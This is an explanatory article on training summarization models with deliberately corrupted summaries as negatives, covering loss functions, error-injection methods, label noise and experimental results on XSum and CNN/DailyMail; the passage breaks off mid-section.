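# Training language models on factual-error negatives for factuality and faithful summaries

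## What is a factual-error negative?

A *factual-error negative* is a text with at least one false or unsupported claim, used in training as an example of what to avoid, normally alongside a correct text on the same subject. A model might, for example, write a summary that moves an event to the wrong town, or a biography that credits someone with a prize they never won. Researchers usually train models for such tasks by raising the probability they assign to good examples, but some have also tried using bad ones. Most of the work concerns news summaries, long factual answers and answers based on retrieved documents.

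*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), which presents a training method for news summarizers, gives a simple example. The reference summary, the human-written one that comes with the article, reports that a "rare" short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" is now recuperating well, according to the RSPCA, an animal-welfare charity. A program makes a negative by replacing "Flintshire" with "Bettisfield", another place name from the same article, and leaving every other word unchanged. Both sentences are grammatical, and a reader without the article could not tell which is right.

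Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire. The program picks a replacement at random and does not check the result, so the altered sentence might be true. A negative made by rule is therefore only presumed false. We will assume from here on that the owl turned up elsewhere in the county and the village name is wrong.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

A summary is *faithful* if it agrees with its source document and *factual* if it agrees with the facts of the world. When the source is wrong, a summary can be one without the other. If the news article said the owl came from Flintshire when it really came from Cheshire, the Flintshire summary would be faithful but not factual, and a summary that said Cheshire would be factual but not faithful.

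A summary can also be factual but unfaithful, when it adds something true that the source does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary correctly gives it as 2016. So does a summary by a language model, which must have got the date from its earlier training.

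Maynez and colleagues sort unfaithful content by where it comes from. An *intrinsic error* misstates or contradicts something in the source. Bettisfield is an example, since the name comes from the article but the summary uses it falsely. An *extrinsic error* adds something the source does not support. In another of Cao and Wang's negatives, a language model filled in the blanked-out place name without access to the article and placed the owl in "a field in South Yorkshire".

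An extrinsic error can be true, so "error" is a slightly awkward term. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a passage on the Ebola and COVID-19 vaccines that does not mention China. In a summary of that passage, the statements that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials and that it has not are both extrinsic errors, although the first is true. Cao and Wang do not count added content as an error if Wikipedia confirms it, and label it "world knowledge" instead.

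Usage has also changed since the summarization work. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, argues against classing factuality under hallucination at all. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates the two, because checking factuality requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination only requires a comparison with the evidence the model was supposed to use. Two papers that report fewer "hallucinations" may therefore have measured different things.

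### Why correct examples are not enough

Ordinary training on references minimizes the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the article, $y_t$ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ of the reference, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$. After "found emaciated in", the only term is the one for Flintshire. Bettisfield appears nowhere in the formula.

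The false alternative's probability falls somewhat, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. Raising the probability of "Flintshire" lowers the probability of every other candidate, with larger drops for the more likely candidates. But the probability of "north Wales" falls in the same way, even though it would have been true. The loss has no term that distinguishes false alternatives from true ones.

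Training on the correct sentence also makes the false one more likely, because of what the two share. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured this kind of spillover in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on the preferred replies in a dialogue dataset and tracked the probability of the rejected replies, which they left out of training. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more likely than the preferred ones. The model is tiny by present standards and the replies differed in general quality rather than in truth, so the size of the effect may not carry over to summaries, but the mechanism probably does. Training on the Flintshire sentence makes a model more likely to produce sentences about owls, rescue and the RSPCA, including the Bettisfield sentence.

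Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, describe another problem with imitation, using the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always outputs "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always correct, but its loss is enormous whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, will likely have a lower loss despite being less accurate.

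### Three losses that use the negative

**Unlikelihood training** acts on single tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, devised it to stop models from repeating themselves, with no thought of factual errors. For a summary of an article, their loss at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{UL}} = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr).$$

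The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. $\mathcal{C}^t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at that position, $c$ is one of them, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If Bettisfield is in the set and we treat the name as one token, its penalty (with $\alpha = 1$) is 0.22 when the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.9.

That version requires someone to know which token is wrong. Cao and Wang tested a blunter one, which penalizes every token of the negative $y'$:

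$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y'|} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)\bigr),$$

where $|y'|$ is the length of the negative. They added it to the cross-entropy loss with equal weight. The owl pair exposes a difficulty. The two sentences have the same first seven words, so over that stretch cross-entropy raises exactly the probabilities that the penalty lowers. The sum $-\log p - \log(1-p)$ is smallest at $p = 0.5$. Taken alone, this pair would pull the model toward a fifty-fifty chance of "owl" after "short-eared", where the word ought to be close to certain.

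**Contrastive learning** acts on representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. It pulls the representations of correct texts together and pushes those of incorrect texts away. Cao and Wang's loss for one article is

$$\ell_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ run over the $n$ correct summaries, and $k$ runs over both the correct and the erroneous ones. In the main version, the representation $h_i$ of summary $y_i$ is the average of the model's last-layer outputs over all tokens, passed through a small extra network. $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $h_i$ and $h_j$, which ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss, and Cao and Wang set it to 1. The factor in front divides the sum by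 $n(n-1)/2$, the number of pairs of correct summaries. The loss needs at least two correct summaries, but most articles come with one, so Cao and Wang make a second by machine-translating the reference into German and back.

Suppose the Flintshire summary is $y_i$, its back-translation is $y_j$ and the Bettisfield summary is the only negative. If both have a similarity of 0.9 to $y_i$, the fraction is one half and its contribution to the loss is 0.69. If training reduces the negative's similarity from 0.9 to 0.1, the contribution drops to 0.37. It cannot fall below 0.13, because cosine similarity is bounded. The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ sums $\ell_{\text{CL}}$ over the training set and the weight $\lambda$ is 1. The model computes $h_i$ from both the article and the summary, so the separation can depend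 on the article, but the formula does not require it to.

**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) acts on whole responses. Its data are *preference pairs*, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. For the owl, the prompt $x$ is the article with a request for a summary, the chosen response $y_w$ is the Flintshire sentence and the rejected response $y_l$ is the Bettisfield sentence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that, for one pair, is

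$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more likely the response is under the model in training than under the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

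The formula comes from reinforcement learning, where the goal is a model that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ while staying close to the reference model. For the best such model $\pi_r$, the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, which gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, and the rest can be computed from the two language models' probabilities, so there is no need to train a separate reward model.

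At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the Flintshire sentence and halving that of the Bettisfield sentence lowers the loss to 0.63. Quartering the second probability and leaving the first unchanged has the same effect, because the loss depends only on how much the first changes relative to the second. In Rafailov and colleagues' setting, people decide which response is better. For factual errors, the label can come from knowing which text someone altered, or from a *verifier*, a model or procedure that judges whether a source or other evidence supports a claim.

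### Counting supported claims

To find out whether any of this training helped, researchers need a score for factual errors. Marking a whole text right or wrong is too coarse for anything longer than a sentence, and often for a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies by the ChatGPT of that year, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their measure is *claim-level precision*, the share of a text's claims that have support:

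$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } K \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}.$$

Here $y$ is the text and $K$ is the chosen body of knowledge. The owl summary contains roughly six claims: the owl is short-eared, it is rare, it was emaciated, it was found in a certain place, it is recovering well, and the RSPCA is the source of the news. If the article supports every claim except the location, Bettisfield, the negative scores 5/6, or 83%, rather than the zero it would get under all-or-nothing scoring. The reference scores 100%.

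Min and colleagues acknowledge the score's limitations. It treats every claim as equally important, although the place may matter more to a reader than the species. It also measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less, and a summary consisting only of "An owl is recovering" gets a perfect score.

Claim-level precision measures faithfulness when $K$ is the source document and factuality when $K$ is Wikipedia or the web. The choice of $K$ can reverse a ranking. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scored human and model summaries on five datasets with four claim-splitting metrics that check against outside knowledge, and the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When the check used only the source document, the human summaries in one dataset, SciNews, scored below the average of the five models because their writers had added true information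 that the source did not contain.

### The two news datasets and the question they raise

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. In these summaries, 83% of two-word sequences do not occur in the article. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the source, with about 54% new two-word sequences. They are also longer, averaging 56 tokens for articles that average 781, according to *Get To The Point* (2017).

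XSum's reference summaries, which serve as the correct texts in these pairs, often contain claims that their articles don't support. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators compare 500 of the summaries with their articles. In 76.9% of them, all three agreed that at least one word lacked support. Nearly all of the unsupported material was extrinsic, the kind of background a journalist adds from memory, and presumably most of it was true. So in a typical XSum pair, both the reference and its corrupted version go beyond the article, and the difference a model learns between them cannot simply be that one is supported and the other is not.

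Even with a perfectly faithful reference, a model could get the pair right for the wrong reason. It may have learned a *response-only cue*, a feature that separates chosen from rejected texts whatever the source says. Perhaps the chosen texts in the training pairs tend to name well-known counties and the rejected ones obscure villages, or a swapped name fits its sentence a little less smoothly than the original did. All three losses fall just as readily for a model that uses the cue as for one that uses the article, so only a separate test can tell them apart. Suppose someone rewrites the owl article so that the bird really is in Bettisfield. A model that checks the article should now prefer the sentence it previously learned to avoid, while a model that relies on the cue would still prefer Flintshire. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) builds a definition on the same idea, in which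 a faithful model is given two contexts that differ only in the key fact, answers from the one that contains it, and abstains on the other.

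## How are factual errors put into a text?

The name "Bettisfield" in the owl summary came from a simple rule that swaps one name for another. Such rules take little compute and leave a record of which word changed. Methods that use language models produce a wider range of errors, but it is harder to be sure that the result is false.

### Swaps, negation and noise

Most later work starts from the rules that Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wrote to train a classifier, FactCC. The classifier reads an article and a sentence and decides whether they are consistent. Their program picks a random sentence from a news article, not from its summary, and keeps it as a correct example. It makes more correct examples by translating the sentence into another language and back. Then it applies four edits that should make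 a sentence false:

- An entity swap replaces a name with another name from the article. "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said".
- A number swap does the same with numbers and dates, so a lien of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million.
- A pronoun swap turns "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife".
- Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, or removes it. "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

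The program also repeats or drops random words, because the summarizers of the time sometimes did so. It adds this noise to both correct and incorrect examples without changing their labels.

The entity and number swaps need only a tagger that finds names and numbers. But the rules don't fit every sentence. The owl summary has no number or pronoun, so only two of the four edits, the entity swap and negation, can be applied to it. The entity swap treats people, places and institutions as one group, so it could produce an owl "found emaciated in RSPCA". Negation can be applied to either "is" or "have". Negating "is" produces a clean error, that the owl is not now recuperating well, but negating "have" makes the sentence end with "the RSPCA have not said", which hardly anyone would write.

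All of these are intrinsic errors, since every new name or number comes from the article. The rules also rarely produce errors about who did what. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) applied them to reference summaries and sorted the results by type. When the rules did produce an intrinsic error about an event, the cause was nearly always a pronoun swap.

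Extrinsic errors can be made by swapping in names from a larger pool than the source document. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of factuality metrics, draws replacements of the same type from the source document for intrinsic errors and from the whole collection of documents for extrinsic ones. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) does the same for scientific and clinical summaries, with a setting for the share of names and numbers to replace. Replacements from the larger pool may be implausible, since a BBC summary about an owl could be given the name of any place mentioned in the collection.

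### Filling blanks and finishing sentences

Cao and Wang restricted the entity swap to names of the same type, so a place can only replace a place. Their program makes one negative for each name in the reference. In the owl example, it could also replace the RSPCA if the article mentions another organization.

For extrinsic errors they use mask-and-fill, the method that put the owl in a field in South Yorkshire. The model that fills the blank is BART, which is pretrained to restore missing text. They sample three versions per name and keep a version $y'$ only if it contains a name that is in neither the article $x$ nor the reference $y$:

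$$E(y') \not\subseteq E(x) \cup E(y),$$

where $E(\cdot)$ is the set of names in a text. The South Yorkshire owl passes this filter. So would an owl in "north Wales", if the article never uses the phrase, although that would be true. The filter tests whether a name is new, not whether it is false.

A second version masks relations. A grammatical parser finds linked words, such as "found" and "Flintshire", and the program masks the phrases around both. Once the gaps are filled, the program keeps the new summary if it contains a link that is absent from both the article and the reference, counting synonyms as matches. This can change what happened as well as where. In the owl summary, BART filled the gaps with "dead" and "London", producing a summary in which the bird was found dead and is now recuperating well. A reader can spot that contradiction without seeing the article.

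Cao and Wang themselves note a related weakness. BART doesn't see the article, so its text can drift off topic, which makes the negative too easy for a summarizer to recognize. They therefore also regenerate summaries from a prefix. A summarizer reads the article, receives the reference up to the name, and writes the rest, sampling each word from the most likely candidates up to a combined probability of 0.7. Given a prefix ending in "found emaciated in", it continued with "Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre to recover". When the prefix ended at "found", it wrote that the owl came from the grounds of a former coal mine and was in care in Somerset.

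Again they take three continuations and keep those that contain a new name or, in the version that cuts before a relation, a new relation. The name filter discards continuations that only mix up names from the article, so the method yields mostly extrinsic errors even though the summarizer has access to the source. Regeneration also changes everything after the prefix, so the negative includes the wildlife centre, which may well be correct, along with Nottinghamshire. The prefix itself never contains an injected error.

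These methods are easy to run at scale. From about 204,000 XSum training articles, Cao and Wang generated 438,003 negatives by swapping entities, 360,795 by filling in names and 993,694 by regenerating relations.

*FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to fill gaps in reference summaries and uses it to generate errors. A parser extracts predicates (roughly, verbs) and their arguments (who, what, where) from the article and the reference. During training for intrinsic errors, the model receives a shuffled list of these pieces and a reference with gaps, and learns to restore the original. To make negatives, the program removes the right pieces from the list, so the model has to use wrong ones. From a story about two Pennsylvania judges who plead guilty to federal fraud charges, it wrote that "many of the children" face those charges. For extrinsic errors, the right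 pieces are missing during training too, so the model learns to make something up. A label in the input specifies which type of error to produce. In a manual check of 200 negatives, the model produced the requested type 94% of the time for intrinsic errors but only 65% for extrinsic ones. Utama and colleagues suspect that copying from the list is easier than inventing.

### Replacing the words that carry the facts

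Many facts contain no name at all. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, look for the words that matter by deleting the others:

1. Delete stretches of up to three words from the reference, for up to three rounds, and collect all the shortened versions.
2. Score each version with a small language model, and keep the few that it finds most probable.
3. Among these, choose the version that best predicts what comes next. A summary sentence often has no natural successor, so the program finds the article sentence that matches it and uses the one after that.
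4. Treat the surviving words as the factual fragment. In the full reference, replace them with similar words from the article, drawn at random from the nearest matches.

Similarity here means closeness of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, "letter" becomes "request". In the owl example, the fragment might include "emaciated", which an entity swap would never change. It could become "injured" if that word appears in the article.

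The recipe needs a language model and embeddings but no name tagger. It cannot produce a detail from outside the article. Because it chooses similar words, it typically fails by picking a synonym. If it replaces "recuperating" with "recovering", the negative is still true, and the algorithm does not check for this. Replacing words one at a time can also make the sentence ungrammatical.

### Summarizing a fake document

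Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, generate new summaries as negatives instead of editing the reference. They train one model to expand a summary into a document and another to summarize documents. The first model has to invent details, and some of them end up in the second model's summary, which becomes the negative. From the owl summary, the first model might invent a farmer who found the bird and a date for its release, and the negative might then include the claim that the owl is back in the wild.

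Either model might reproduce the correct facts if it had already seen the article in training. Wang and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and make the negatives for each part with models trained on the other four, which takes ten models per dataset. They also discard the 10% of negatives closest in wording to the reference, or 20% for WikiHow, a dataset of how-to articles whose short summaries the models often reproduced exactly.

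This recipe can produce negatives that get whole events wrong. One reference says that business leaders in Wales have called for a taskforce on the result of the Brexit referendum. In the negative, the UK government promises to work with businesses after the vote. However, the recipe offers no way to choose the type of error. It also doesn't record which words are false, so the negatives are of little use for a loss that acts on single tokens. The negative in the Brexit example also strays somewhat from the article's subject.

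### Asking a language model for a named error

The simplest method with an instruction-following model is to describe the error and ask for it. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) does this to train models that judge faithfulness, using a separate prompt for each of five error types. Most of the prompts require the model to first break the main clause into subject, predicate, object and attributes such as time and place, and state how it will change the sentence. The model then rewrites one part and leaves the rest unchanged.

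Suppose the model takes the owl's recovery as the main clause. Possible results for the five types would be:

| Requested error | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Entity | A barn owl is recuperating well |
| Predicate | The owl is getting worse |
| Circumstance | The owl is recuperating slowly |
| Linking | The owl recovered before someone found it emaciated |
| Out of context | The RSPCA is to open a new owl hospital |

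Flintshire appears unchanged in all five because it is part of the owl's description, not an attribute of the main clause. A prompt this specific also determines where the errors occur.

Alfano and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, struggled to insert mistakes, and they added a run with the 72-billion-parameter version. They also tried an indirect method, close to Wang and colleagues', in which the model writes a version of the article with contradictory instructions and then summarizes that version faithfully.

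In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) use nine strategies to create six types of error. Several produce subtle errors that a swap would not. One turns a forecast into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another shortens a precise term, such as "net revenue attributable to the parent company", to "net revenue". A third merges two sentences and attributes the actions in both to one subject. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses only two modes, one that replaces names with related false values and one that adds baseless details while paraphrasing.

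Prompting can in principle produce any error that someone can describe, but the model doesn't always follow the instructions and tends to repeat the same patterns. *FRED* (2025), which deals with financial text, calls systematic errors during insertion "inevitable". To counter them, it uses three different models, draws the error types at random, and scales the number of errors to the length of the passage.

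The prompting method also affects the quality of the inserted errors. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) reports a human evaluation of 50 generated texts, scored from 0 to 2, where 2 means that every inserted error fits the definitions and 1 means that at least half do. Texts with errors inserted one after another averaged 1.66, and texts from one-shot prompting averaged 1.1. The scores for realism were lower, at 1.36 and 0.9 respectively.

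### When the edited text is still true

None of these methods guarantees a false text. In Utama and colleagues' check, 14% of the intrinsic negatives and 19% of the extrinsic ones were still consistent with the article. The model had sometimes guessed the missing phrase or chosen one that meant much the same. This happened even though the program removes near-duplicates of the right answer, such as "The Queen of England" when the summary has "The Queen", and deletes one argument from every extracted fact so that the model cannot copy a true statement.

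Wang and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether negatives for 100 documents from each of three datasets were faithful. By majority vote of three workers, 19% of the team's own negatives were judged faithful for XSum, 34% for GigaWord, a headline dataset, and 32% for WikiHow. For negatives made with Cao and Wang's method, the shares were 60%, 40% and 39%, respectively.

The second set of figures covers only Cao and Wang's fourth strategy, not swaps or mask-and-fill. This strategy takes a summarizer's own output, without injecting errors, and keeps it if the model gave low probability to the start of some name or number. The 60% is still surprising, because the workers judged 64% of an ordinary BART summarizer's XSum output to be faithful, so by their judgments the low-probability rule hardly selects for errors. I would not rely too much on those judgments, though, because Cao and Wang's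 own annotators found extrinsic errors in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries and so must have been much stricter than the crowd workers.

The best figure comes from Bai and colleagues, whose expert annotators confirmed the inserted error in 95 of 100 samples. The judges, texts and standards differ too much between studies to rank the methods. For injected errors, a mislabelling rate between one in twenty and one in three seems realistic, and methods with no published check are probably not at the low end.

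Three kinds of filter go beyond testing for novelty. Bai and colleagues use a language model to check that a compressed phrase distorts the meaning rather than paraphrasing it. Alfano and colleagues, who say they cannot guarantee their labels, have the model in training judge each sentence. They keep an example only if the model's answer matches the intended label within three tries. This removes many mislabelled examples, but presumably also correct ones that the model finds hard. The most reliable method is human labelling after the edit. For *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), annotators sorted many small edits of the same summary into consistent, inconsistent and borderline, and the benchmark excludes the borderline cases. Human labelling is also the most expensive method, and it suits a test set better than a training set with a million negatives.

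### When the wording gives the edit away

Even a negative that really is false may contain a response-only cue. Utama and colleagues measured this by training classifiers on the summary sentences alone, without the articles. On FactCC's data, the best classifier told correct from incorrect sentences with 82% accuracy, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. It reached 78% on DocNLI, a dataset that includes summaries with words replaced by a language model, and 69% on their own data, which is lower but still well above chance. Bad grammar may not explain all of this, because a grammatical sentence can still be implausible whatever the article says, such as one about a coach named Bordeaux.

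Swapping only items of the same type removes the crudest cases. Utama and colleagues also reduce the extracted phrases to a basic form ("plans to give" becomes "plan to give"), so the model has to learn to inflect them to fit the sentence. Neither measure helps with a fluent sentence that contradicts itself, like the one about the dead owl.

### When the reference is wrong

Most recipes assume the reference is correct, but in XSum it often isn't, so the labels in a pair can be reversed. Suppose the owl's reference had named a county that the article never mentions, and the swap replaced it with the village where the article says the bird was found. The program would label the faithful summary as the error and the unfaithful one as correct.

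Kryściński and colleagues avoid starting from unsupported sentences by editing sentences from the article itself, which the article supports by definition. As a result, their examples look more like copied news sentences than summaries. Bai and colleagues have language models write a new summary, match each of its sentences to evidence in the source, and rewrite any sentence the source doesn't support. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, a person verifies the starting summary before it is edited.

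Cao and Wang keep the references as they are but filter the back-translations they use as extra correct summaries, because translation sometimes introduced new names or altered quotations. After filtering, about 89% of XSum articles had a second correct summary, compared with only 32% of CNN/DailyMail articles.

The main recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | Errors it can make | Errors it misses | Typical failure |
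|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based swaps and negation | Wrong name, number or pronoun; reversed claim | Invented details; most confusions of who did what | Odd grammar; swapped name also true |
| Mask-and-fill | Invented names and relations | Most mix-ups of names from the source | Off topic; self-contradictory; true but new |
| Regeneration from a prefix | New names and relations that fit the topic | Errors in the opening words | Correct text mixed in with the error |
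| Replacing factual fragments | Wrong nouns, verbs and adjectives from the article | Details from outside the article | Synonyms; broken grammar |
| Summarizing a fake document | Almost any, including whole events | None in principle, but no choice of type | Faithful after all; off topic |
| Prompting for a named error | Any that the prompt describes | Any that it leaves out | Model fails to comply or repeats its habits |

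## Did corrupted summaries make summarizers more faithful?

Most experiments found a small improvement in faithfulness, and part of it also appeared when the negatives contained no constructed errors. The work dates mainly from 2021 to 2023. Researchers usually fine-tuned BART or PEGASUS, two similar pretrained models, on news summaries. The versions in Cao and Wang's experiments have 400 million and 568 million parameters. Both are far weaker than today's models, which may not improve by the same amount.

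### Choosing between swapped names

In an early approach, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*) left the summarizer unchanged and trained a classifier to help correct its output. They took XSum reference summaries whose names all appear in the article, swapped names for others of the same type from the article, and trained the classifier to score the original above the altered version. At test time, a program checks a new summary for names and numbers that don't appear in the article and creates alternative versions using ones that do. The classifier then picks the best version, which can be the original summary.

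In one case, this corrected the date of Ban Ki-moon's re-election as UN Secretary-General from 2007 to 21 June 2011. The classifier changed 13.3% of BART's summaries. Experts examined 95 of these and found 23.8% faithful before the change and 59.5% after. Over the whole test set, that amounts to about five more faithful summaries per hundred.

The corrections also introduced new errors. In the sample, the share of summaries with extrinsic errors fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but the share with intrinsic errors rose from 1.7% to 29.1%, because a wrong replacement always comes from the article. One summary said, correctly but without support from the article, that Helmut Kohl had died at 87, and the classifier changed his age to 39. In training, one of the options had always been right. Here the article contained no correct replacement, but the classifier still selected a number from it.

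### Training the summarizer on errors

Cao and Wang used the negatives to train the summarizer itself. They fine-tuned both models on XSum and CNN/DailyMail with cross-entropy plus their contrastive loss, randomly drawing five negatives per article on XSum and four on CNN/DailyMail. They tested seven kinds of negative separately. Six had errors injected by swaps, mask-and-fill, regeneration or FactCC's editing rules. The seventh was low-confidence summaries, which are a summarizer's own outputs in which it assigned low probability to some name or number. For comparison, they also trained models on the same seven sets with the unlikelihood loss.

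The main measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from the summary and answers them from the article, and vice versa, then combines the two scores. It is a rough guide, since its correlation with the share of words that annotators had marked as wrong was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail, where −1 would be perfect.

Contrastive training scored higher than unlikelihood training on the same negatives in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and 11 of 14 with PEGASUS. Unlikelihood training sometimes lowered scores. On XSum, ordinary BART scored 33.09, while the three worst unlikelihood models scored 30.86, 32.01 and 32.41. All three were trained on negatives that a summarizer generated from the article. The drop may have occurred because the unlikelihood loss penalizes every word in these negatives, including the many correct ones.

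The contrastive models improved on ordinary training, but not by much:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Contrastive, seven kinds of negative |
|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 33.09 | 33.15 to 33.35 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 50.94 | 50.96 to 51.05 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 32.50 | 32.96 to 33.21 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 50.21 | 50.85 to 51.17 |

Mixing low-confidence summaries with another kind raised BART's best scores to 33.40 and 51.32. On XSum, the contrastive summaries shared fewer words with the references. That isn't necessarily bad, since many XSum references contain unsupported claims.

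Human judges saw a clearer difference. Three of them compared BART summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of the ordinary model, without knowing which system had written which. These are the percentages of judgments that rated the new summary more or less factually consistent, with ties making up the rest:

| Training | XSum: better | XSum: worse | CNN/DailyMail: better | CNN/DailyMail: worse |
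|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, names filled in by BART | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| Contrastive, summaries of other articles | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Contrastive, low-confidence summaries | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

One XSum article covered a tweet about a former member of the Ulster Defence Regiment (UDR). The ordinary model expanded the abbreviation as "Ulster Unionist Party", while the model trained on low-confidence summaries expanded it correctly.

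The judges agreed fairly well about factual consistency. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.62 on XSum and 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail. For informativeness it was only 0.33 and 0.34. Cao and Wang describe the low-confidence model as more informative than ordinary training on XSum, but in their results it won 8.7% of those comparisons and lost 13.0%. Some of the gain in faithfulness may therefore have come from leaving information out.

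### The control without constructed errors

The model trained on summaries of other articles is the most important control. Training handles articles in small groups called batches, and this model's negatives were the other summaries in the batch. For the owl article, a negative might be a summary about a football transfer. That summary could be entirely true of its own article, and a model can tell it from the owl summary by topic alone.

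On CNN/DailyMail, these negatives did about as well as low-confidence summaries. The gap between 20.7% and 20.0% is two judgments out of 300. So the ratings are not evidence that the gain on this dataset required factual errors.

On XSum, the in-batch model won 21.7% of comparisons with ordinary training, and the low-confidence model won 31.3%. After subtracting losses, their advantages were about 11 and 24 percentage points, so just under half of the benefit appeared without any negatives about the same article. The QuestEval scores for PEGASUS show a similar split. On CNN/DailyMail, in-batch negatives raised the score to 51.03, close to the best result of 51.17. On XSum they raised it only to 32.64, while the best kind of negative reached 33.21.

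It is unclear why unrelated summaries should help. *CoNT* (2022), a study of contrastive learning for text generation, found that a model already separates such summaries from the correct text before any contrastive training, so there should be little left to learn from them. The benefit might instead come from the other half of the loss, which the in-batch model also used. That half pulls the reference toward its back-translation and may make the model less dependent on one exact wording.

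Cao and Wang's judges also recorded how each model fixed the ordinary model's errors. Both contrastive models replaced wrong names and numbers with correct ones more often than the unlikelihood model did. This suggests that they were using information from the article, but one of them, the in-batch model, did so without training on any constructed errors.

Even the gap on XSum doesn't prove that injected errors help, because the judges never rated a contrastive model trained on them. The low-confidence summaries are a model's own output, and crowd workers in Wang and colleagues' later check considered 60% of them faithful. They are also fluent and on topic, which might matter as much as their errors. On QuestEval, models trained with entity swaps scored 33.30 and those trained with masked relations scored 33.35, about the same as with low-confidence summaries, so injected errors may have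 worked equally well. But all these scores are within 0.3 points of ordinary training, and QuestEval is too rough to show whether they did.

### Comparing the summary with the article

Cao and Wang's contrastive loss compares summaries only with other summaries. Liu and colleagues added two losses to BART's training, one of which compares summaries with the article. For this loss, the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, computes representations of the article, the reference and the negative. Training then moves the article's representation toward the reference's and away from the negative's.

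The other loss acts on the output, and only at the positions where the program replaced a word:

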